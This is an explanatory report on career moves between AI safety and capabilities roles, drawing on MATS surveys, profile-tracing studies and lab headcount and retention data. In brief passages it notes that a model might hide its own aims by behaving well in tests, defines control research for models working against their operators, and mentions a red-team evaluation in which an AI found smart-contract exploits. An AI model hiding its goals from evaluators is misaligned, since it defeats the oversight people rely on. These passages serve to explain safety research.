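# Career Flows of Researchers Between AI Safety Roles and Capabilities Roles

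## What counts as a safety role, a capabilities role and a move between them

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a system's pursuit of ends its makers did not intend. Many safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable systems, and others train under people who do. Some later take jobs or found companies that make AI more powerful or useful. People in the field disagree about whether these moves have sped up AI development. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because the same job can look like safety work to one observer and product development to another.

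A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A lab trains a model in two broad stages. Pretraining is a very large training run over text and other data, and post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills.

A safety role is a job whose main stated purpose is to make AI systems less dangerous. Examples are jobs in alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and testing for dangerous capabilities. A capabilities role is a job whose main purpose is to make AI systems more able or more useful as products, such as designing pretraining runs or improving a model's coding.

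Newcomers often reach safety roles through a safety programme, which is a fellowship, course or mentorship scheme that prepares people for them. MATS, the largest such research fellowship, took 446 fellows in its first four years. Its summer 2026 programme lasts twelve weeks and gives each fellow a mentor, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The mentors come from non-profits, government institutes, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow may work under a lab employee well before applying to a lab. Funders call building such schemes capacity-building. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and university groups in that category.

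Three flows of people are at issue:

- Graduates of safety programmes take jobs at frontier labs, in either kind of role.
- Safety researchers move into capabilities or product work, at the same company or a new one.
- Founders who give safety as a reason for starting a company go on to advance capabilities there.

A job at a frontier lab is not necessarily a capabilities role, so classifying it requires looking at the work involved. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours classifies jobs by role: its job board has shown 39 open posts at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, with a note that these are only safety, policy and security roles. A harsher critic could classify jobs by employer and count every hire at a lab as a gain for capabilities.

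### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that "all safety work is capabilities work". (MATS sponsors the podcast, and the host has donated to MATS.) Kidd argued that theory alone has not been enough, so safety researchers have to experiment on capable models, and what they learn gets out. The only exception he could imagine was a sealed laboratory with huge resources and a fully trusted staff who released nothing until the end.

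This holds best for post-training, where the standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Post-training can produce a safer model, one that does what the user meant and declines dangerous requests. The same training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for. Kidd used a common analogy in which capabilities researchers build an aeroplane's engine and safety researchers do the steering. He pointed out that more passengers board once the plane lands where they want to go, which gives more reason to build a faster engine.

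Interpretability is easier to place on the safety side. A model that had acquired aims of its own might hide them by behaving well in tests, but researchers who could read its internal workings might still detect them. The benefit to capabilities is less direct. An engineer who can see why a model fails at a task can fix it more easily. According to Kidd, most interpretability work doesn't need the newest models. Groups outside the labs do excellent research on openly available models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, which are roughly as capable as the frontier models of a little while ago. If he is right, access to the best model is a fairly weak reason for an interpretability researcher to join a lab.

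Evaluations set a model tasks and score the results. In one project that Kidd described, MATS researchers and Anthropic's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) put an AI system in a simulated environment with real smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The system found exploits worth $4.6 million. This result is a useful warning, but automatically scored tasks can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is adjusted according to its scores. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found Anthropic advertising several jobs for people to build such environments and train models in new capabilities. Someone who has spent two years writing tests for dangerous capabilities already has many of the skills these jobs require, even if the tests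 themselves never reach a training team.

The last area is how a weaker judge, human or machine, can supervise a stronger model. Much of this work assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one, especially when the judge can read the stronger model's reasoning and the model cannot read the judge's. A method that worked would let people keep control of systems that outperform them. It would also let a lab reliably grade work too hard for its staff to grade, and use those grades to train the model to do that work better. Kidd does see a case for being at the frontier in this area, because some of the failures worth studying appear only when the stronger model has surpassed its supervisor.

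*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, is more critical of this last area. Around 2018, alignment researchers had three proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. The essay argues that the proposers then built RLHF, and that little of that engineering differed from what a far-sighted person trying to advance capabilities would have done. It concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has "lost most of its meaning".

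That conclusion seems too strong as a claim about jobs. If all safety work were capabilities work in every sense that mattered, there would be no moves between the two to count. Neither Kidd nor the essay goes that far in practice. Kidd says only that some safety research advances capabilities more than it needs to, and the essay contrasts alignment researchers with capabilities researchers, whom it describes as responding mainly to local incentives. The examples do show that a job's purpose is a poor guide to the work's effects. Purpose still matters, because it determines what a manager asks for and which results count as success.

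### Research roles and implementation roles

Frontier labs also treat safety research and production implementation as distinct jobs, according to a MATS report based on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Researchers explore new ideas for making models safe, while implementers put the ideas that work into the model customers use. Implementers must fix harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions, coding or getting facts right. According to the report, nobody outside a frontier lab can study that problem, and the work requires senior software engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry.

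For implementation jobs, the labs draw heavily on engineers already in the company, who know its systems and standards. Fellows from outside have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they bring a speciality such as evaluating language models. MATS, which places fellows and knows this market closely, calls its report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, so it can't be used to estimate percentages.

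If the description is right, a programme that asks graduates about their first job will mostly find research roles. A record of employers will not show later transfers into implementation, because they happen inside the company. A study that starts from programme graduates will also miss the product engineers whom labs reassign to safety implementation.

Safety and capabilities roles also require similar skills. MATS's interviewees wanted candidates who could navigate a large production codebase, and some suggested that programmes give fellows shared computing clusters and big model codebases to practise on. That practice would improve fellows' capabilities engineering about as much as their safety implementation.

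### One career, three counts

A hypothetical researcher spends her first year on a fellowship at a safety programme, where she writes a paper on catching models in false statements. Independent testers adopt its method. She then joins the alignment team at a frontier lab and works for two years on a reward model that scores another model's answers for honesty during training. The lab builds it into its main assistant, customers like the result, and sales rise. In her fourth year she transfers to the post-training team. The stated purpose of her new job is to make released models safer, and she spends the year teaching the model to refuse to help with weapons.

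How many times has she moved between safety and capabilities?

| Stage | By job title | By stated purpose | By use made of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme fellow, year 1 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Alignment team, years 2–3 | Safety | Safety | Capabilities |
| Post-training team, year 4 | Capabilities | Safety | Safety |
| Moves counted | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under the job-title rule, which here includes the team name, she made one move, out of safety in year four. Under the stated-purpose rule, she made none. Under the use rule, she made two, leaving safety in year two, when by title she had just joined an alignment team, and returning in year four, when by title she left. Sorting by employer gives one move, in year two, regardless of what she did afterwards.

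Job titles are easy to collect and a second coder can check them, but they are often uninformative. Labs give many employees the title "member of technical staff", and if her profile listed only that title for both lab jobs, the year-four transfer would not show up in the data.

Stated purpose comes closest to what a researcher took the job to do, and the definition of a safety role above is based on it. Its weakness is that it depends on someone's account of what the work is for. *What just happened?* describes how John Schulman gave an alignment reason for OpenAI's work in 2021 on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. He argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest. The essay calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers who joined the project for alignment reasons therefore had safety roles by stated purpose, even though, by use, they were helping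 to build one of the most successful software products in history.

Classifying roles by how the work was used bears most directly on whether safety researchers have sped up AI, but this rule is the hardest to apply. Outsiders rarely know what a lab did with a piece of work. The classification can also change later, since a method that goes unused for three years and then goes into a product would turn an old safety job into a capabilities job. The table also doesn't show that coders must choose one category for work that serves both purposes, such as an honesty score that also pleases customers, and different coders will choose differently.

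The available sources do not all classify roles by the same rule. Surveys mostly record what respondents see as the purpose of their work, and public profiles record job titles. Only a project's history can show how the work was used. Two studies of the same hundred people could therefore report very different numbers of moves and both be correct.

### How many people work on each side

The labs do not publish the size of their safety staff. The most recent outside estimate comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. When the labs declined to give figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of an estimated workforce of more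 than 11,000 (figures printed in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*).

Glass.ai's definition is wider than the definition of a safety role above. It includes people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for finding flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. But a search of public pages misses staff who say little about their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, and none offered better ones. Anthropic, which had 119 people in the count, said it spreads safety work across its main teams. That may well be true, and it means the total depends on how much ordinary model development a company may count as safety work.

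A field-wide tally of staff at about 115 organisations in September 2025 found roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. It leaves out academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. It can't be added to the Glass.ai figure because both include lab staff. Their counts of those staff also differ. The tally includes 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, a third of the number Glass.ai found six months later. Hiring may explain some of that gap, but Glass.ai's wider definition probably explains more.

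There is no comparable count of capabilities researchers. Subtracting 373 from 11,000 would not give one, because a large share of the remaining staff sell software, run offices or practise law. Denain and Hutcheson found that in early March 2026 research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. The shares among existing staff may differ, since a single advertisement may produce ten hires or none. If the workforce at all four labs did match those research shares, it would include about 800 to 1,300 researchers, including safety researchers. According to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of company figures, OpenAI's headcount includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may sit outside Google DeepMind, so the totals also need to be treated with care.

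The ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff at these four labs could be 28 to 1 if everyone outside the safety count is classed as capabilities staff, or as low as 1 or 2 to 1 if only researchers count and the postings are representative. The lower figure is surely too low for capabilities roles in general, because it leaves out the engineers who keep training runs going and turn models into products.

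## Surveys of people who completed safety training programmes

Headcounts show how many people hold each kind of job at one moment, but not how many capabilities staff once trained for safety work. One way to find out is to ask the people who trained, and MATS has surveyed its former fellows several times. Responding is voluntary, though, and those who have left safety may be the least likely to respond.

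### The MATS survey of 2024

The earliest detailed data come from MATS's 2024 alumni survey. Seventy-two former fellows answered, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of these, 49 per cent (35 people) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control. Control research is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. Another 29 per cent (21 people) were doing alignment research independently, often on a grant. One person (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities. The remaining fifth fell into other categories.

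Taken at face value, these figures are reassuring. People doing safety research outnumbered people doing capabilities work by 56 to 1, or by 35 to 1 without the independent researchers. In March 2026 a commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* used the second ratio to answer a reader who worried that such programmes feed capabilities teams. The commenter estimated that about three people go to capabilities for every hundred who go to safety.

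MATS first published the capabilities figure as 7 per cent, which would be five of the 72 respondents, and later issued an erratum that reduced it to one respondent. Two more people who worked on capabilities responded late. Counting them gives 3 of 74, or 4 per cent, and lowers the ratio of alignment and control jobs to capabilities jobs from 35:1 to about 12:1.

Respondents also described their jobs in their own words, and one wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which covers both safety and capabilities work. A survey that allows one category per person has to count the whole job as one or the other. Only one person was counted under capabilities, so reclassifying this respondent would either double the published capabilities share or reduce it to zero, depending on where they were counted.

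### The margin of error

Suppose that every fellow has the same unknown chance p of ending up in capabilities, and that the 72 who answered are a random sample. The exact 95 per cent interval (statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson interval) then contains every value of p that would not make the observed count too surprising. For one person in 72, the two ends solve these equations:

- Lower end: 1 − (1 − p)^72 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.04 per cent.
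- Upper end: (1 − p)^72 + 72p(1 − p)^71 = 0.025, which gives p = 7.5 per cent.

The survey is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from one fellow in 2,800 to one in 13. This interval around the corrected figure includes the 7 per cent that MATS originally reported and then withdrew as a mistake. If the two late answers are counted, the interval runs from 0.8 to 11.4 per cent.

That calculation treats the respondents as a sample from a very large group, but MATS heard from nearly half of a small one. This would narrow the interval somewhat if non-response were random. It probably wasn't, because someone who has left safety for a pretraining team has less reason to fill in a form from a safety programme and may not want to explain the move.

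A response rate of 46 per cent implies about 157 alumni, about 85 of whom did not answer. If a share q of those 85 worked on capabilities, the share of all alumni who did so was (1 + 85q) / 157.

| Capabilities share among the 85 who did not answer | People this adds | Share among all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 5% | about 4 | 3% |
| 10% | about 9 | 6% |
| 20% | 17 | 11% |

None of these rows is an estimate, because the survey has no information about people who did not respond. But if one non-respondent in ten worked on capabilities, a fairly modest assumption, the true share would be about 6 per cent, four times the published one. Even if every non-respondent was doing safety work, the share would fall by less than one percentage point, but it could rise by much more.

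Only 85 people are missing, so someone could largely fix this problem by spending a day or two looking them up. Tracing careers through public profiles, as was done for one dataset of about 600 people, doesn't depend on anyone returning a form.

### A smaller follow-up

After the main programme, MATS lets many fellows continue their research in an extension phase. Thirty-six fellows took part in the extension that ran from April to July 2024. About five months after it ended, MATS gathered career information from 18 of them. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had not found a job.

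Those groups account for all 18, so the summary lists nobody as working on capabilities. But when discussing individual cases, MATS mentions one person who had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. If that person was among the 18, the summary must count them as doing at least some safety-related work. One in 18 would be nearly 6 per cent, but the exact confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 27 per cent, so the case barely improves the estimate of the rate.

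Evidence from MATS gives some indication of how people move from safety training into capabilities work. Most of the fellows wanted to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded, although several had tried. In its survey at the end of the extension, fellows' plans already included technical roles in capabilities and general engineering. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter reported hearing MATS participants say, at least partly as a joke, that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't get safety jobs. This is hearsay, but it fits a market in which more people finish safety training than safety teams will hire.

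The job market may have eased since then. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that the non-profit FAR AI was doubling. He also said that hiring managers had money and open roles but struggled to find candidates who met their standards. Fellows who fall just short of those standards are probably the most tempted by capabilities jobs, if capabilities teams would hire them.

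Survey results also depend on when people are asked. About three quarters of MATS fellows now go on to an extension of six to twelve months, so most would still be doing the research they came for if surveyed soon after the main programme. Another forum commenter warned that the ratio of safety to capabilities careers may look better at the start than a few years later, because people who begin enthusiastic about safety don't always stay that way. MATS would have to survey the same people repeatedly to measure that change.

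### MATS's figures for 2025 and 2026

*Apply to MATS 9.0* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished the programme before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at a group of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and several non-profits. Another 10 per cent had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active, though some of these founders may also be in the 80 per cent. MATS gave no figure for alumni in capabilities roles, which isn't surprising in an advertisement for the programme, but it did not explain what the remaining fifth were doing.

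Kidd gave the same 80 per cent in early 2026, this time as a share of all 446 fellows. He described these as permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some of the fellows were independent researchers living on grants. About 98 per cent of fellows had work of some kind. If both figures are right, at most 18 per cent of fellows, or about 80 people, work on capabilities. The actual share could be lower, because the 18 per cent could include people in other jobs, such as teachers, traders and web developers.

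The ceiling holds only if the 80 per cent really are in safety roles. An alumnus on a lab's post-training team might describe the job as safety work, and MATS would count them in that figure.

MATS surveyed former fellows again in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses and used 106 of them in an analysis of how it selects applicants. If the survey went to all former fellows, a little over a quarter replied, a much lower rate than in 2024. The analysis describes the respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and it recommends treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

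The employment figures are hard to interpret. According to the written summary, between 50 and 80 per cent or more of respondents in each cohort work at AI safety organisations, but no cohort in the accompanying table is below 83 per cent. There is a heading for definitions of the outcomes, but no definitions follow it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the column for frontier labs covers only employees or also people who collaborate with a lab or work there temporarily. The survey also sorts people by type of employer rather than by role, so even clear figures would not show how many respondents work in safety roles and how many in capabilities roles.

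The analysis also treats a blank answer as a "no". This is cautious for publications or grants, since it makes alumni look less successful, but it would make the results of a question about capabilities work look more reassuring. Anyone who preferred not to answer would be counted as not doing that work.

### The 8 to 1 ratio

The most informative recent figure comes from a March 2026 comment in the same discussion of capacity-building in which the 2024 percentages resurfaced. According to MATS's longitudinal career data, the commenter wrote, "our alumni are employed in safety to capabilities roles 8:1". The words "our alumni" show that the commenter is at MATS. Longitudinal data follow the same people over time, which the earlier surveys did not do.

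A ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities implies a much higher rate of capabilities work than the 2024 survey found. The share of alumni in capabilities depends on who counts as employed in safety. If the ratio covers the whole 80 per cent that Kidd mentioned, 10 per cent of alumni, or about 45 of the 446, are in capabilities roles. If it excludes independent researchers, and they still make up 29 per cent of alumni as they did in 2024, the safety share falls to 51 per cent and the capabilities share to a little over 6 per cent, or about 28 people. Both estimates are below the 18 per cent ceiling.

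The 2024 survey could plausibly have missed that many. The true share would have been 10 per cent if about 17 per cent of non-respondents were working on capabilities, and 6 per cent if about 11 per cent were. The two figures could also differ because alumni changed jobs after 2024, or because later cohorts contained more people who wanted lab jobs of any kind. MATS may also have classified jobs in its career data by title, which would put the person who wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" in a different category.

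The comment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It gives no counts, dates or rule for classifying jobs, and MATS has attached no dataset to it. An outsider can't tell whether the 8 to 1 ratio is based on 400 careers or 90. The ratio could also be much higher or lower depending on how the commenter counted people who do both kinds of work.

Even so, 8 to 1 is probably closer to the truth than 56 to 1. It apparently comes from career records rather than a single round of voluntary answers, and it is less flattering to MATS than the figure already in circulation. The commenter may not have seen the number as an admission, though, because they think a programme could do some good at a far worse ratio. Until MATS publishes the records, a fair estimate is that between one in twenty and one in eight alumni work on capabilities, with the middle of that range more likely than the ends.

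### Other programmes

All of these figures come from MATS and may not carry over to other programmes that Kidd says prospective fellows should consider, such as ARENA, SPAR, ERA, LASR Labs and Pivotal. These programmes differ from MATS in ways that would affect where people end up. SPAR, for instance, is a remote mentorship scheme, while MATS brings most of its fellows to Berkeley or London, where they meet lab staff in person. MATS is also highly selective, accepting about 4 or 5 per cent of initial applicants according to Kidd, and 15 per cent of its fellows already have a doctorate.

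A programme's selectivity could raise or lower the share of its graduates who go into capabilities work. Strong candidates can get the scarce safety jobs, so fewer of them need a fallback, but capabilities teams would also most like to hire them. A course that trains many beginners might send almost nobody to a frontier lab and still have a poor ratio of safety to capabilities roles if few of its graduates found safety work.

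Some people also attend more than one programme. Kidd advises applying to several, since experience at one helps people get into another. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, came through a student group at Harvard, an interpretability bootcamp and the Alignment Research Center, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Each of these could list him as a success. Adding up the alumni totals of several programmes would therefore count some people two or three times, including those who ended up in capabilities.

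### Whether programmes cause these careers

We cannot infer what alumni would have done without the programme from the fact that 80 per cent of them work on safety, or that 10 per cent work on capabilities. MATS selects people who already want to work on safety and are good at research. Many would have entered the field anyway, and labs would have hired some of those now in capabilities even if they had not attended.

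Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and many similar programmes, has the largest body of evidence on this question. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list, in their own words, the four most important influences on their careers, so they could give answers such as "my partner". Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding.

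*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, whose author works on that team, describes several faults in the survey. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, when the field was much smaller. The author says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but gives no corrected figure.

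The survey is also of limited use for studying moves into capabilities work, because Coefficient Giving chose respondents who were doing, or might do, work it considered valuable. Some were employees of AI labs, but the team had little reason to seek out someone who had gone through a university group and then joined a pretraining team. A sample chosen largely for good outcomes can suggest what contributed to them, but not how often the same influences led to other outcomes.

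The 60 per cent also mostly reflects things other than training programmes. University groups had the most mentions (82), followed by 80,000 Hours (66) and effective altruism conferences (38). Six people named MATS, seven named the machine-learning bootcamps run by Redwood Research, and five named an online course in AI safety fundamentals. That makes at most 18 mentions, from about 5 per cent of respondents. About twice as many people (37) named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. MATS was new in 2022 and would surely be named more often in a survey today.

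The same author collected personal accounts from people now working in the field, and warns that the selection is cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, thought that having peers at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously might have brought her to the same view six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell said he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, though more slowly. All three could truthfully name a programme or group among their top influences, but only Hobbhahn said that the outcome would not have happened otherwise.

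MATS has asked its fellows more directly what they would have done without the programme. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, which covers a cohort of 63, 24 per cent said they might have spent that winter on independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Fellows could choose several answers. The programme improved work that the first group might have attempted anyway, while the second group may include people it brought into safety who would otherwise have been in industry, perhaps even in capabilities roles. If one of them later returns to industry, it would be odd to blame the programme for their whole career there.

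These answers, however, cover only one winter of a career. Kidd has argued that the right comparison is a world in which junior researchers apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That seems a reasonable picture of what the keenest applicants would do, but it fits the 21 per cent less well.

The 2025 survey offers some evidence on how MATS might affect careers. Respondents most often credited it with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). MATS concluded that skills mattered less than connections and credentials, but this is true only if one adds the last three answers together. Almost all of these benefits carry over to capabilities work, because capabilities teams also want people with research skills, a good CV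 and a reference from a senior researcher at a lab. Whatever makes MATS effective at getting people into safety jobs should therefore make it fairly effective at getting them into capabilities jobs too, if they want them.

Self-reports won't separate these effects, because people in safety roles have an obvious reason to credit a safety programme and people on pretraining teams may have reasons not to. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications, scored those that passed a first screen, and advanced roughly 600 people to a final stage, where mentors ranked them. About 120 received offers and others went on a waiting list. People who narrowly received an offer should be similar in ability and ambition to those who narrowly missed one, so a difference in their later careers would be decent evidence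 of the programme's effect. If the near-misses joined capabilities teams as often as fellows did, MATS would be adding few people to those teams, whatever its alumni ratio.

The comparison would take a few years, and mentors' rankings may reflect qualities that themselves affect careers. Some rejected applicants would also get into another programme, which would shrink the apparent effect. The comparison would still provide much stronger evidence than any of the surveys. Kidd has written that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by a programme or its funders. MATS already has the ranked lists that such a team would need.

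## Careers traced from public profiles

Many former fellows publish their job histories on LinkedIn and personal websites, so an outsider can find out where they work without asking them. The researcher lists the people to follow, copies each person's jobs and their dates, assigns every job to a category and counts the moves between categories. The count doesn't depend on who answers a survey, and because the jobs are dated, a single search can recover a history that would otherwise take several rounds of surveys.

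The weak step is assigning jobs to categories, because a title such as "member of technical staff" doesn't identify the person's team or task. Even more specific titles can be ambiguous. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026), a paper on how labs divide up technical work, places most practitioners on a spectrum between research and engineering. Many research engineers publish extensively, and some research scientists write production code. A reader therefore can't be sure from the title "research scientist" that a job is mainly research, let alone research on safety.

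Transfers inside a company are even harder to see. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives an example from outside safety. Of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, 13 have since left the company. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the 29 within a year, some of them to projects connected with Gemini. A list of employers would show the 13 departures but few of the reassignments.

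### Alumni of nine fellowships

Christopher Clay applied this method to safety programmes. He collected the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. MATS accounts for 218 of them, followed by GovAI (118), ERA (84), Pivotal (67), Talos (62), Apart Labs (52), PIBBS (31), Tarbell (21) and IAPS (12). These figures add up to slightly more than 647, presumably because some people attended two fellowships.

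During a summer research project, Clay used the profiles to estimate that 80 per cent of these alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When a reader later asked how many worked for frontier labs, and how many of those were in capabilities, Clay answered 4.5 per cent, or around 30 fellows, not counting people explicitly on safety teams.

Both numbers are rough. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged for himself whether each person worked in safety. He had no formal definition and said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He calls the results directional and has offered to revisit them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, cautions that the true figure may well be lower than 80 per cent, particularly for short or remote programmes.

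The 4.5 per cent figure is based on employer and team, so it could be too high or too low as an estimate of the share doing capabilities work. It is too high if some of the 30 are lawyers, policy staff or security engineers, or do safety research on a team whose name doesn't mention safety. It is too low if other alumni build capabilities at start-ups, chip companies or smaller AI developers, or are on safety teams but do work that goes mainly into products. If the 80 per cent figure is right, at most a fifth of the alumni work on capabilities.

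In MATS's surveys, fellows from one programme classified their own work, whereas Clay used public information to classify the work of people from nine programmes. The same fellow could count as safety in a survey and still be one of Clay's 30. The 1.4 per cent in MATS's 2024 survey and Clay's 4.5 per cent could therefore both be accurate, and the gap between them is not evidence that capabilities work has tripled.

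The overall rate also depends on the mix of programmes. GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell, which prepare people for policy work or journalism, account for about a third of the profiles, and few of their fellows have the experience that a capabilities team wants. If none of the 30 came from those four, the rate among everyone else would be about 7 per cent. If all 30 had been at MATS, the rate among its 218 alumni would be 14 per cent. Without a breakdown by programme, the MATS rate could be anywhere from 0 to 14 per cent, a range that includes the 6 to 10 per cent implied by MATS's own ratio of 8 to 1.

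Looking people up doesn't depend on their replying, but Clay could find only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of the total. For MATS the proportion is close to half, at 218 out of 446. People who have left safety may drop the fellowship from their profile, just as they may ignore a survey, though senior safety researchers may also drop it once they have better things to list. If 10 per cent of the alumni Clay could not find had lab jobs of the kind he counted, the share of all alumni with such jobs would be between 7 and 8 per cent.

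A programme could avoid this problem by starting from its own list of fellows, as MATS may have done for the ratio of 8 to 1. But MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, asks the new analyst to supply "a reliable pipeline of fellow outcome data" and describes MATS's view of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The 8 to 1 ratio depends on that kind of data, which is a reason to trust it somewhat less.

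Clay's profiles could also help show whether people leave safety work over time, a question the surveys left open. He says the dataset could show retention after one, two and three years. It contains personal information, so he shares it only on request, but someone else could still obtain it and recode the jobs from a written definition. The 4.5 per cent figure is more than a year old, and some of those 30 people have probably changed jobs since.

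Even a low rate could soon mean a fair number of people. *Talent Constraints* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. At Clay's rate, 90 to 110 of them would end up in lab jobs outside explicit safety teams. The true number would be somewhat smaller because some people finish more than one fellowship, as about a fifth of those in Clay's dataset had.

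### Movement across the AI industry

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a far larger collection of profiles in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They traced how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records from the data company Revelio Labs.

They compared the title and description of each job with a dictionary of 213 terms and classed the job as AI-related if any term appeared. When a person's next job was at a different firm, they recorded a move, dated it by the start of the new job and classed it by the job the person had left. If w(i, j) is the number of AI workers who moved from firm i to firm j in a given year, then:

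net flow of firm i = Σⱼ w(j, i) − Σⱼ w(i, j)

The first sum is everyone who arrived from another firm in the network and the second is everyone who left for one.

Li and colleagues found that AI hiring had become more concentrated. The tenth of firms that hired the most received 56 per cent of AI workers who changed firms in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. Yet the leading firms kept changing. In an average year, about 73 per cent of the most central firms in the American AI network kept that position, compared with about 90 per cent in the network for other workers. (A central firm is one that attracts people from firms that are themselves central.)

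Neither finding concerns safety, because the coding only separates AI workers from non-AI workers. An alignment researcher and a pretraining engineer who described their work would both count as AI workers. If both wrote only "member of technical staff", they would probably both count as non-AI workers, because Li and colleagues put any job without a matching term in that category. A dictionary of safety terms might distinguish them better, but product engineers also write "evaluation" and "robustness" on their profiles.

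The choice of firms is a bigger obstacle. The study covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes non-profits, government institutes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held throughout the period. It also treats each corporate group as one firm, so Google DeepMind is counted as part of Alphabet. The study stops in 2022, partly because Revelio's records of job changes are less complete after that. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, so the study misses almost all of the hiring race that followed.

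### Movement between frontier labs

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) is a much smaller study of the labs themselves. It maps the links between about 60 named people, chosen for their leadership roles, and around 40 organisations through jobs, research collaborations and investments. Fletcher and Khan found that safety-oriented people who left OpenAI went mainly to Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially oriented people tended to stay or come back. In their view, this pattern concentrates safety expertise outside the largest lab.

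The network separates people from organisations, but not safety jobs from capabilities jobs. "Safety-oriented" describes a person's outlook, which they may keep in a job that mostly improves products. "New ventures" is equally broad. It includes both Safe Superintelligence, which says it aims to build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything, and Thinking Machines Lab, where a former OpenAI vice-president of research and safety joined several people who had worked on GPT-4o's post-training. Fletcher and Khan think that so much knowledge in one place could speed up capabilities development there. A safety-oriented person who leaves OpenAI for a new company may therefore not have taken a safety role. The 60 prominent careers in the network are also not a sound basis for estimating how often the thousands of less visible staff move between safety and capabilities roles.

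Workforce-data firms cover many more people. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million careers, compared staff retention at the labs. Fortune (2025) said the retention figures cover employees hired over the last two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they measure how many people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's description is more plausible, because nobody can measure two-year retention for people who joined less than two years ago.

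Nolan reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. Zeki divided the number of people who joined each company by the number who left.

| Company | 2021 to early 2023 recruits still there after two years | Arrivals per departure, technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
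| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

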